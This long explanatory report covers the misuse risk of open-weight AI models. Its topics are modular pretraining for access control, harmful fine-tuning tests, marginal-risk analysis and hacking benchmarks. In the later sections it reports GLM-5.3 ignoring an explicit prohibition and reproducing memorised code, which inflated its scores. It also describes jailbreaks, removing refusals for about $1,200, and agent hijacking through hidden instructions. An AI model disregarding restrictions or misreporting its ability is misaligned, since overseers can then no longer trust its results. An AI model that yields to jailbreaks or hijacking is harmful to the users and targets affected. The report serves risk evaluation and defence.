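Filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities, which is why Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument". A developer that wants to offer virology abilities to vetted laboratories but not to anyone else would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the firm AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

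GRAM gives every layer of the model a small block of extra weights for each sensitive subject, such as virology. Training on virology texts always updates the virology blocks but updates the shared weights only some of the time, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in those blocks. Deleting them leaves a model that behaves much like one trained without the virology texts. A developer could publish that version and keep the complete one for vetted customers of its own service.

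The researchers tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model, with separate blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With the blocks deleted, the model lost its knowledge of the four subjects about as thoroughly as a model trained on filtered data, and GRAM needed one training run where filtering needed five. GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, as is likely in practice. A filter misses unlabelled virology texts, so the whole model learns from them, but GRAM's virology blocks still absorbed much of their content.

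The researchers fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each subject to see whether the deleted knowledge would come back. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering and far better than unlearning. The researchers give exact figures for a smaller experiment with children's stories, in which a score of 1 means that a model predicts stories on a removed topic as well as one trained on everything. Fine-tuning raised GRAM's score from 0.77 to 0.86 and an unlearned model's from 0.84 to 0.98.

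An attack using half a million tokens is mild, at around one six-hundredth of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say that it represents a limited adversary, and that a stronger one should expect to recover part of the deleted knowledge. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that resistance improved with size, though in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They state in their summary that Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models, although its chief executive has called the method promising, according to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*.

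A model with its virology blocks removed can still read a virology paper that a user gives it, as can a filtered model. Both methods also work less well on abilities closely tied to useful ones. Hacking is the hardest case, much harder to separate than virology, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and these depend on being good at programming. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise, so there was no separate set of documents to leave out.

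### Testing the worst case before release

Since no safeguard is certain to last, a developer can test how dangerous its model would be without any. In this worst-case testing, the developer fine-tunes the model for harm before release and measures the result. If even that version stays below a dangerous level, the developer can publish the weights without relying on the model to refuse harmful requests.

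OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model until it almost never refused, which did not reduce its general ability. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another at hacking exercises.

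OpenAI compared both versions with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The biology version of gpt-oss improved a good deal, partly because it no longer refused, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by a single point. The hacking version hardly improved. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches, and without hints it solved none of the exercises in simulated networks. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released it.

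This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it concerns the model an attacker could make rather than the one the developer publishes. But it only estimates how capable an attacker could make the model, and the true limit may be higher. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist data, used simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers also have years to improve on the developer's attempt, with better tools and training methods than existed at release.

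The result cannot be applied to newer models either. Poor planning and clumsy use of tools limited gpt-oss at hacking in August 2025, and developers have since worked hardest to remove those weaknesses. A developer would have to repeat the test for each capable model, and few seem to do so. As of their October 2025 survey of model reports, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Outsiders cannot tell whether Z.ai's safety evaluation of GLM-5.3 included such a test.

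### Open problems and missing reports

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in protecting open-weight models. The problems concern choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them after release.

Researchers have made progress on some items on the list. One is the suggestion that tamper resistance might last longer if developers built it in during pretraining, which Glarou and Jaggi's results support, at least for small models. Another is that every research group tests its defences differently. *TamperBench* now offers a common set of attacks and scores, which outsiders can apply to any published model. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still considers it uncertain how well such safeguards would work against real attackers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*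 also notes that nobody has demonstrated the more deeply embedded ones at the scale of frontier models.

Methods for tracing models are less developed. A developer can hide a watermark in a model's weights or behaviour to recognise copies later, but quantisation, fine-tuning or merging with another model can make it undetectable. People routinely do all three for legitimate reasons. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one derives from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole repository such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

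It is also hard to find out which protections developers use. Casper and colleagues read the reports on ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in a few sentences, and only the report on gpt-oss mentioned tampering tests. None mentioned training against tampering, staged release or tracing. The report on Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these five measures. A company may have used protections it did not report, and American companies can be just as secretive. Fortune (2025) quoted Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, on filtering at OpenAI and Anthropic: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". GLM-5.1 came without a technical report of its own, so self-hosters have to test its weights to find out what protection they contain.

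## Marginal risk: how to measure what one release adds

Testing the weights shows what an attacker could do with a model, but not how much of that they could already do with a search engine, an older open-weight model or a closed service. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't, given the other tools and defences that exist. For one kind of attack, the expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a success causes.

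"Marginal" here means additional, as in economics, so a marginal risk can be very large. It can also be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the concept into a six-step procedure, based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for organisations with an interest in open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They tried the procedure on two kinds of misuse:

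| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and the attackers | Lone hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Assess the existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
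| 3. Assess the existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, layer their protections and pay people who report flaws | Online platforms can take down known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can use models fine-tuned to depict a particular person; several real incidents |
| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Models also help defenders find and fix flaws | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
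| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not tip the balance towards attackers | Models already in circulation remain usable whatever safeguards later ones have |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly covered some of the steps. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

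The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumptions in the last row. Models can now find and exploit flaws with little human help, so most of the analysis would need to be redone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only known kinds of misuse. They also acknowledge that it isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of publishing or the drawbacks of withholding.

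### How people have used the framework

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting organised by Columbia University and Mozilla, summarised the six steps within three months. In July 2024 NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications, said the marginal risks and benefits of open models were extremely difficult to quantify. It suggested watching the leading closed models for early warning, since open models would probably match them within months or years.

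OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are among the few that measured marginal risk before a release. Wallace and colleagues compared a harmfully fine-tuned version of the model with o3 and with other open-weight models, and concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not substantially extend what open models could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which is about the first of the six steps, cites one of the results. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

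Such evidence is rare, even though people in the debate often cite marginal risk. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their criteria for evaluating such models, and most met none. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools.

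### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year at small companies and each success does $1 million of damage. With conventional tools, 2% of attempts succeed. The best existing open-weight model raises the rate to 5%, and a new one would raise it to 6%. A stronger closed model would raise it to 8%, but its safeguards block four out of five attackers, who then use the next best tool available.

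| Tools attackers have besides the new model | Harm without the release | Harm with the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tools only | $20 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| The previous open model | $50 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| The closed model and conventional tools | $32 million | $64 million | $32 million |
| The closed model and the previous open model | $56 million | $64 million | $8 million |

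In the third row, without the release, one fifth of the attackers succeed 8% of the time and the other four fifths succeed 2%, which averages 3.2%. After the release, the other four fifths use the new open model and succeed 6% of the time, which raises the average to 6.4%.

The same release adds between $8 million and $40 million, depending on the baseline. A developer who wants a low figure can compare the model with the previous open one, and a critic who wants a high figure can use a world without AI as the baseline. The last row has the right baseline for a decision about one release, because it includes everything attackers can actually use.

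Marginal risk can also be low because protection elsewhere is poor. If the closed model's safeguards turned away only one attacker in five, the harm in the last row would be $74 million without the release and $76 million with it. The release would add only $2 million, but total harm would be higher. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

Defences can also change the result. Suppose defenders use the new model to repair flaws, and this lowers every success rate by an eighth. In the last row, the harm with the release then falls from $64 million to $56 million, so the release adds no net harm.

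### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody has real figures of this kind for a model like GLM-5.1. Researchers can more easily measure how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models are behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

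Part of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks that test skills such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years of experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

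AISI also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far overall as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not one of the best closed models even when it was new. The headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

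The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro. The extra attempts partly make up for its weaker performance if one success is enough.

AISI mentions several caveats. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few such simulations and because a model that stalls may be bad at long projects rather than at hacking. The results do not cover other abilities, such as biology, or show whether open models would soon match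 the large improvements that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

They have since matched at least some of them. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average and completed it once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro, K3's open-weight successor, matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulations with stronger defences. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the gap was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

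### Why the estimates differ

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer gap for GLM-5.3. Barry and Jaeho Lee published this estimate in October 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, using an index that combines many hacking tests into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists GLM-5.3 at 160 points, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157 points) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162 points). The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

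Most of the difference from AISI's figure seems to come from the choice of dates. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Mantell and Stewart count back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been public for almost two months. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was about four to six months behind.

The tests differ as well. Epoch AI's hacking index draws on cybersecurity benchmarks, including some outside its index of general ability (*Domain-specific ECI*), while AISI uses its own tasks and simulated networks. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. A difference of a month or two between the estimates therefore means little.

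For general ability, the gap looks shorter. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model appearing.

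| Measure | Open-weight model | Months behind | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | Release |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 | Release |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | October 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average | Average over the period |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 | Release of the weights |

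Models with equal scores may not be equally useful. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and data analysis. The best closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

### The time defenders have to prepare

AISI cares about the gap between closed and open-weight models because it gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders with access to it can look for and fix flaws before attackers can get the same ability, without safeguards, from an open-weight model.

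Defenders have already had a head start once on a large scale. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became public, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Fasano and colleagues count GLM-5.3 among those models, which makes the head start about four and a half months.

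Even a finished repair takes time to reach users. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. Publishing a repair can therefore expose people who have not installed it, and a head start that ends before they install it may leave them worse off.

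Attackers can also adapt faster than some defenders. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Five months may be plenty for a browser maker with automatic updates but far too little for a hospital with old equipment.

### Objections to the concept

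The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. Z.ai's models show how this could happen. Their scores on Epoch AI's general index rose from 141.4 for GLM-4.6 (September 2025) to 144.6 for GLM-4.7 (December), 146.6 for GLM-5 (February) and 149.9 for GLM-5.1 (April). Each increase was only two or three points, but the total was 8.5, about as much as the average gap between the best open and closed models.

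The remedy is to measure each release twice, once against the tools available just before it and once against those available on a fixed date. The second comparison shows how much risk has built up since that date. It requires tests that stay the same over time, which is why AISI used only 70 of its 96 narrow tasks. But developers would find it hard to adopt a limit on this accumulated risk voluntarily, because the first company to reach the limit would have to hold back because of everyone else's releases.

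A related complaint is that the baseline includes earlier models that developers also chose to release. GLM-5.3 adds less risk because GLM-5.2 was already public, but Z.ai published GLM-5.2 too. A developer could justify every release by pointing to its previous model or a competitor's.

For a single release this is still the right baseline, because withholding GLM-5.3 would not have removed GLM-5.2 from anyone's computer. But someone judging Z.ai's policy over a year, or writing a rule for all developers, should compare it with a year in which the developers concerned had published none of these models. The baseline should also include releases that competitors will probably make soon, but only from the date they are likely to appear. If a model adds $8 million of harm a year and a rival would publish an equivalent three months later, the release adds about $2 million.

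The third difficulty is that a short gap supports opposite conclusions. The release may add little because a closed model can already do the same things, or it may add risk because defenders have had too little time.

When an open model matches a closed one within months, how much its release adds to the risk depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If attackers can easily get around them, they already have the ability, and the open release gives them little that is new. If the safeguards hold, most attackers get the ability only when an open model reaches it, so a short gap leaves defenders little time for repairs. Judging the effect of the gap therefore also requires the results of attacks on the safeguards and an estimate of how long repairs take.

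Even after a release, it is hard to tell how much risk it added. About a month after Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that an open-weight Claude Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". He expected existing problems to accelerate but no sudden leap in risk. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. Neither the earlier quiet month nor the October disclosures settle how much risk the release added, because nobody can observe the same period without GLM-5.3, and defenders searching for flaws also produce disclosures.

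### GLM-5.1 in April 2026

Suppose the threat is a small criminal group that wants to break into poorly defended company networks. The baseline is what such a group could use just before 7 April 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.1. Epoch AI's general index gives a rough comparison:

| Model | Release | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 |
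| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Open | 146.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Closed | 156.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | Open | 149.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |

GLM-5.1 was 1.7 points ahead of Kimi K2.5, well within the margin of error, and level with a closed model from eight months earlier. Thirteen days later, Kimi K2.6 overtook it. So in general ability, GLM-5.1 gave attackers very little that they didn't already have or wouldn't soon get. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on the same day as GLM-5.1, does not belong in the baseline because ordinary criminals had no access to it.

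How much GLM-5.1 adds to hacking ability is less clear. Z.ai's own CyberGym scores suggest a much larger improvement over GLM-5 than the general index does, but CyberGym tests finding flaws, which is only part of a break-in. AISI's July study tested GLM-5.2 rather than GLM-5.1. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June. It stalled about a third of the way through an attack on an undefended network, so GLM-5.1 would be unlikely to get much further.

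The marginal risk of GLM-5.1 was therefore probably small, at least for this threat. The evidence comes from outsiders, and much of it appeared only after the release. Z.ai could have produced better evidence in April by removing the model's refusals and comparing it with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, both of which anyone could download, on hacking tasks. If it did, it has not published the results.

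## Misuse: what tests and incidents show

People who call an open-weight model dangerous may mean that it has a dangerous ability, that its safeguards don't stop people from using that ability, or that someone has already done harm with it. Testers can check abilities and safeguards in a laboratory, but an investigator can show harm only by tracing a real attack back to the model. There is good evidence that GLM-5.3 has strong hacking ability and weak safeguards, but the evidence of harm is thin and hard to interpret.

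### What the hacking tests measure

Most of the tests concern exploits, which are pieces of code or data that use a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner doesn't want. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and a break-in usually takes further steps after the exploit, so a model can do well on a test of one stage and badly on a test of another.

| Test | What the model has to do |
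|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in software |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw in a browser component into a working exploit |
| Anthropic's binary exploitation test | Take full control of what an open-source program executes |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking exercises |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps |
| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out attacks in several stages, modelled on real incidents |

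ExploitBench is the most useful test for comparisons because several groups have run it on the same models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives a faulty copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points, the first of them for reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Reading and writing the program's memory at will is harder, and arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses, is the hardest.

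Z.ai has publicised its CyberGym results more than any others. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. But a model that finds known flaws, as CyberGym tests, may be much worse at finding new ones. noze's *GLM-5.3* cites the CyberGym paper, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws.

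### Results for GLM and Kimi models

In July 2026, open-weight models were still far behind the best closed ones at writing exploits. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 also trailed generally available closed models such as GPT-5.5, which scored 40.7%. It solved 39% of the hacking exercises in CTF-Archive, while Mythos Preview solved 66% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI ran the closed models without their system-level safeguards, so these figures describe what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

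Kimi K3 did somewhat better later that month, scoring 32% on ExploitBench in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution for any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best publicly released closed models completed it in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

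GLM-5.3 was a much larger step. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its assessment on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the institute's results and CAISI's score for GLM-5.3. Four weeks earlier, the institute had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

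These are the ExploitBench scores, as percentages of the maximum:

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4 | – | – | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24 | 32 | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, August | – | – | 54.4 | – | – |
| CAISI, September | – | – | about 61 | – | – |
| Japanese institute, October | 21.0 | – | 52.1 | 32.6 | – |

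GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 in the table, and Z.ai's own figure falls between the two outside measurements. The table does not show that GLM-5.3 overtook Mythos Preview, because CAISI's September figure counts the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 gained control over what the program executed for eight of the 41 flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 for one and GLM-5.2 for none. Working through all 41 with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw.

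Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, counting only complete exploits. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. On Anthropic's 100 binary exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small and could easily be due to chance. Both models failed in most attempts, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one working exploit.

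Anthropic also ran a test closer to real use, in which a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a local copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a similar page for Firefox. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to set up such a site and get people to visit it, so the exploit is only one step of an attack.

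GLM-5.3 is less reliable at longer attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 scenarios in which it had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. It completed three of them at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In those three, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, found alternative connections through the network and repaired its own scripts. Irregular called this the strongest result it had seen from an open-weight model. The firm had seen closed models make the same kind of progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

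Moonshot tried to limit hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training text and practice environments but kept general programming skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The UK institute nevertheless found K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. The model might have been stronger still without the removal, but the result suggests that good programming skills can make a person or a model capable at hacking without specialised training.

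### Reasons the scores may mislead

A model's score also depends on the software that testers use to run it. When the Japanese institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that controlled the model's reasoning mode and whether later steps included its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

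If testers had stopped after the first run, they would have reported that the new model was worse at hacking than the old one. The institute warns that failing to find an ability in an open-weight model does not prove that the model lacks it, because attackers can choose their own tools, information and settings. This is a serious problem for any developer that wants to show before release that its model is safe, because a low score is convincing only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

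Scores can also overstate a model's ability. The software flaws that ExploitBench uses are public, as are analyses and exploits for some of them, so a model may have seen these in training. The benchmark also runs V8 without the sandbox that confines it in a real browser, so taking over V8 in the test is not the same as taking over someone's computer.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The results probably overstate how well the model finds flaws, because it can spot a planted flaw by comparing the code with a clean version it has memorised, but this doesn't work for a flaw that has been in the program from the start. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly prohibited it. Irregular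 advises organisations to test how reliably such models follow restrictions before giving them more access.

CAISI's other results for GLM-5.2 may reflect the same effect. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 90%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 80%. Familiarity with the public test might explain part of why GLM-5.2 trailed by more on PortBench, though PortBench may also be harder.

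The browser attack at Anthropic is less open to these objections. The flaws were new, so the model could not have remembered them, and the resulting page worked against a complete browser. A single demonstration is little guide to how often the model would succeed, but this one is strong evidence that GLM-5.3's ability is not limited to benchmarks.

### What the models refuse

In a CAISI test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that clearly stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

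But GLM-5.2 never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, where it could work on an exploit for up to 300 turns. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with hacking when a request isn't openly malicious. An attacker can therefore ask for an exploit without stating its purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from writing exploits or attacking simulated networks, and GLM-5.3 didn't refuse in any of Irregular's 13 scenarios.

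Refusing every request for an exploit would also hinder defenders, who write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. An attacker's request often looks the same as a defender's, and a published model cannot check who is using it.

GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI tested, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The result is reason to doubt Z.ai's biology safeguards, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

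GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an e-mail or document to make a model act against its user. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software adapted to each model, though not as long as American closed models. This resistance helps protect a bank that lets the model read its correspondence, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to cause harm.

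CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results apply to self-hosted copies, and Z.ai's own service may respond differently. For the safeguard tests, it left the American models' filters on because the public can use those models only with the filters. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's trained refusals, which a self-hoster can do, so it describes its figures as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Z.ai reported no safeguard benchmark results for the model.

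### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200.

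Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it stands to gain if customers and governments see open-weight models as unsafe. It also chose the attacks, and has presumably protected Claude against the ones it knows best. The comparison with Claude therefore deserves more caution than the results for GLM-5.3 alone.

Other groups' work supports most of what Anthropic found about GLM-5.3. CAISI assessed the model separately and published first, and the Japanese institute later confirmed the large improvement over GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's scenarios, which supports the conclusion that its safeguards are weak. The exact bypass rates come from Anthropic alone, but they make little difference to a skilled attacker, who can spend the $1,200 to avoid refusals. They matter more for beginners, who would have to rely on a clever prompt.

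### Attacks on record

Some attackers do run open-weight models themselves. The Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which attackers put one on a cloud system they had taken over. Stolen computing power lets small groups run models they could not afford to run on their own hardware. The cloud customer pays for the computing power used in the attack and may be the first suspect.

The attacks of October 2026 drew far more attention, although nothing clearly links them to open-weight models. They followed a series of serious vulnerability disclosures nicknamed "Black October". The best known, PHP2Shell, was a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Security researchers hurried to repair them, but news of the flaws leaked and hackers began to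 exploit them (Simon and Roose, *AI found the flaw. Hackers found the leak*, 2026).

Some of the damage was serious. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes attacks by hackers linked to China on targets in four countries. The hackers compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network connected to the US government. Lambert also mentions a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but adds that the industry is a poor indicator of new harm because it has such a long history of thefts. In early December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether there had been a real emergency in October or an overreaction.

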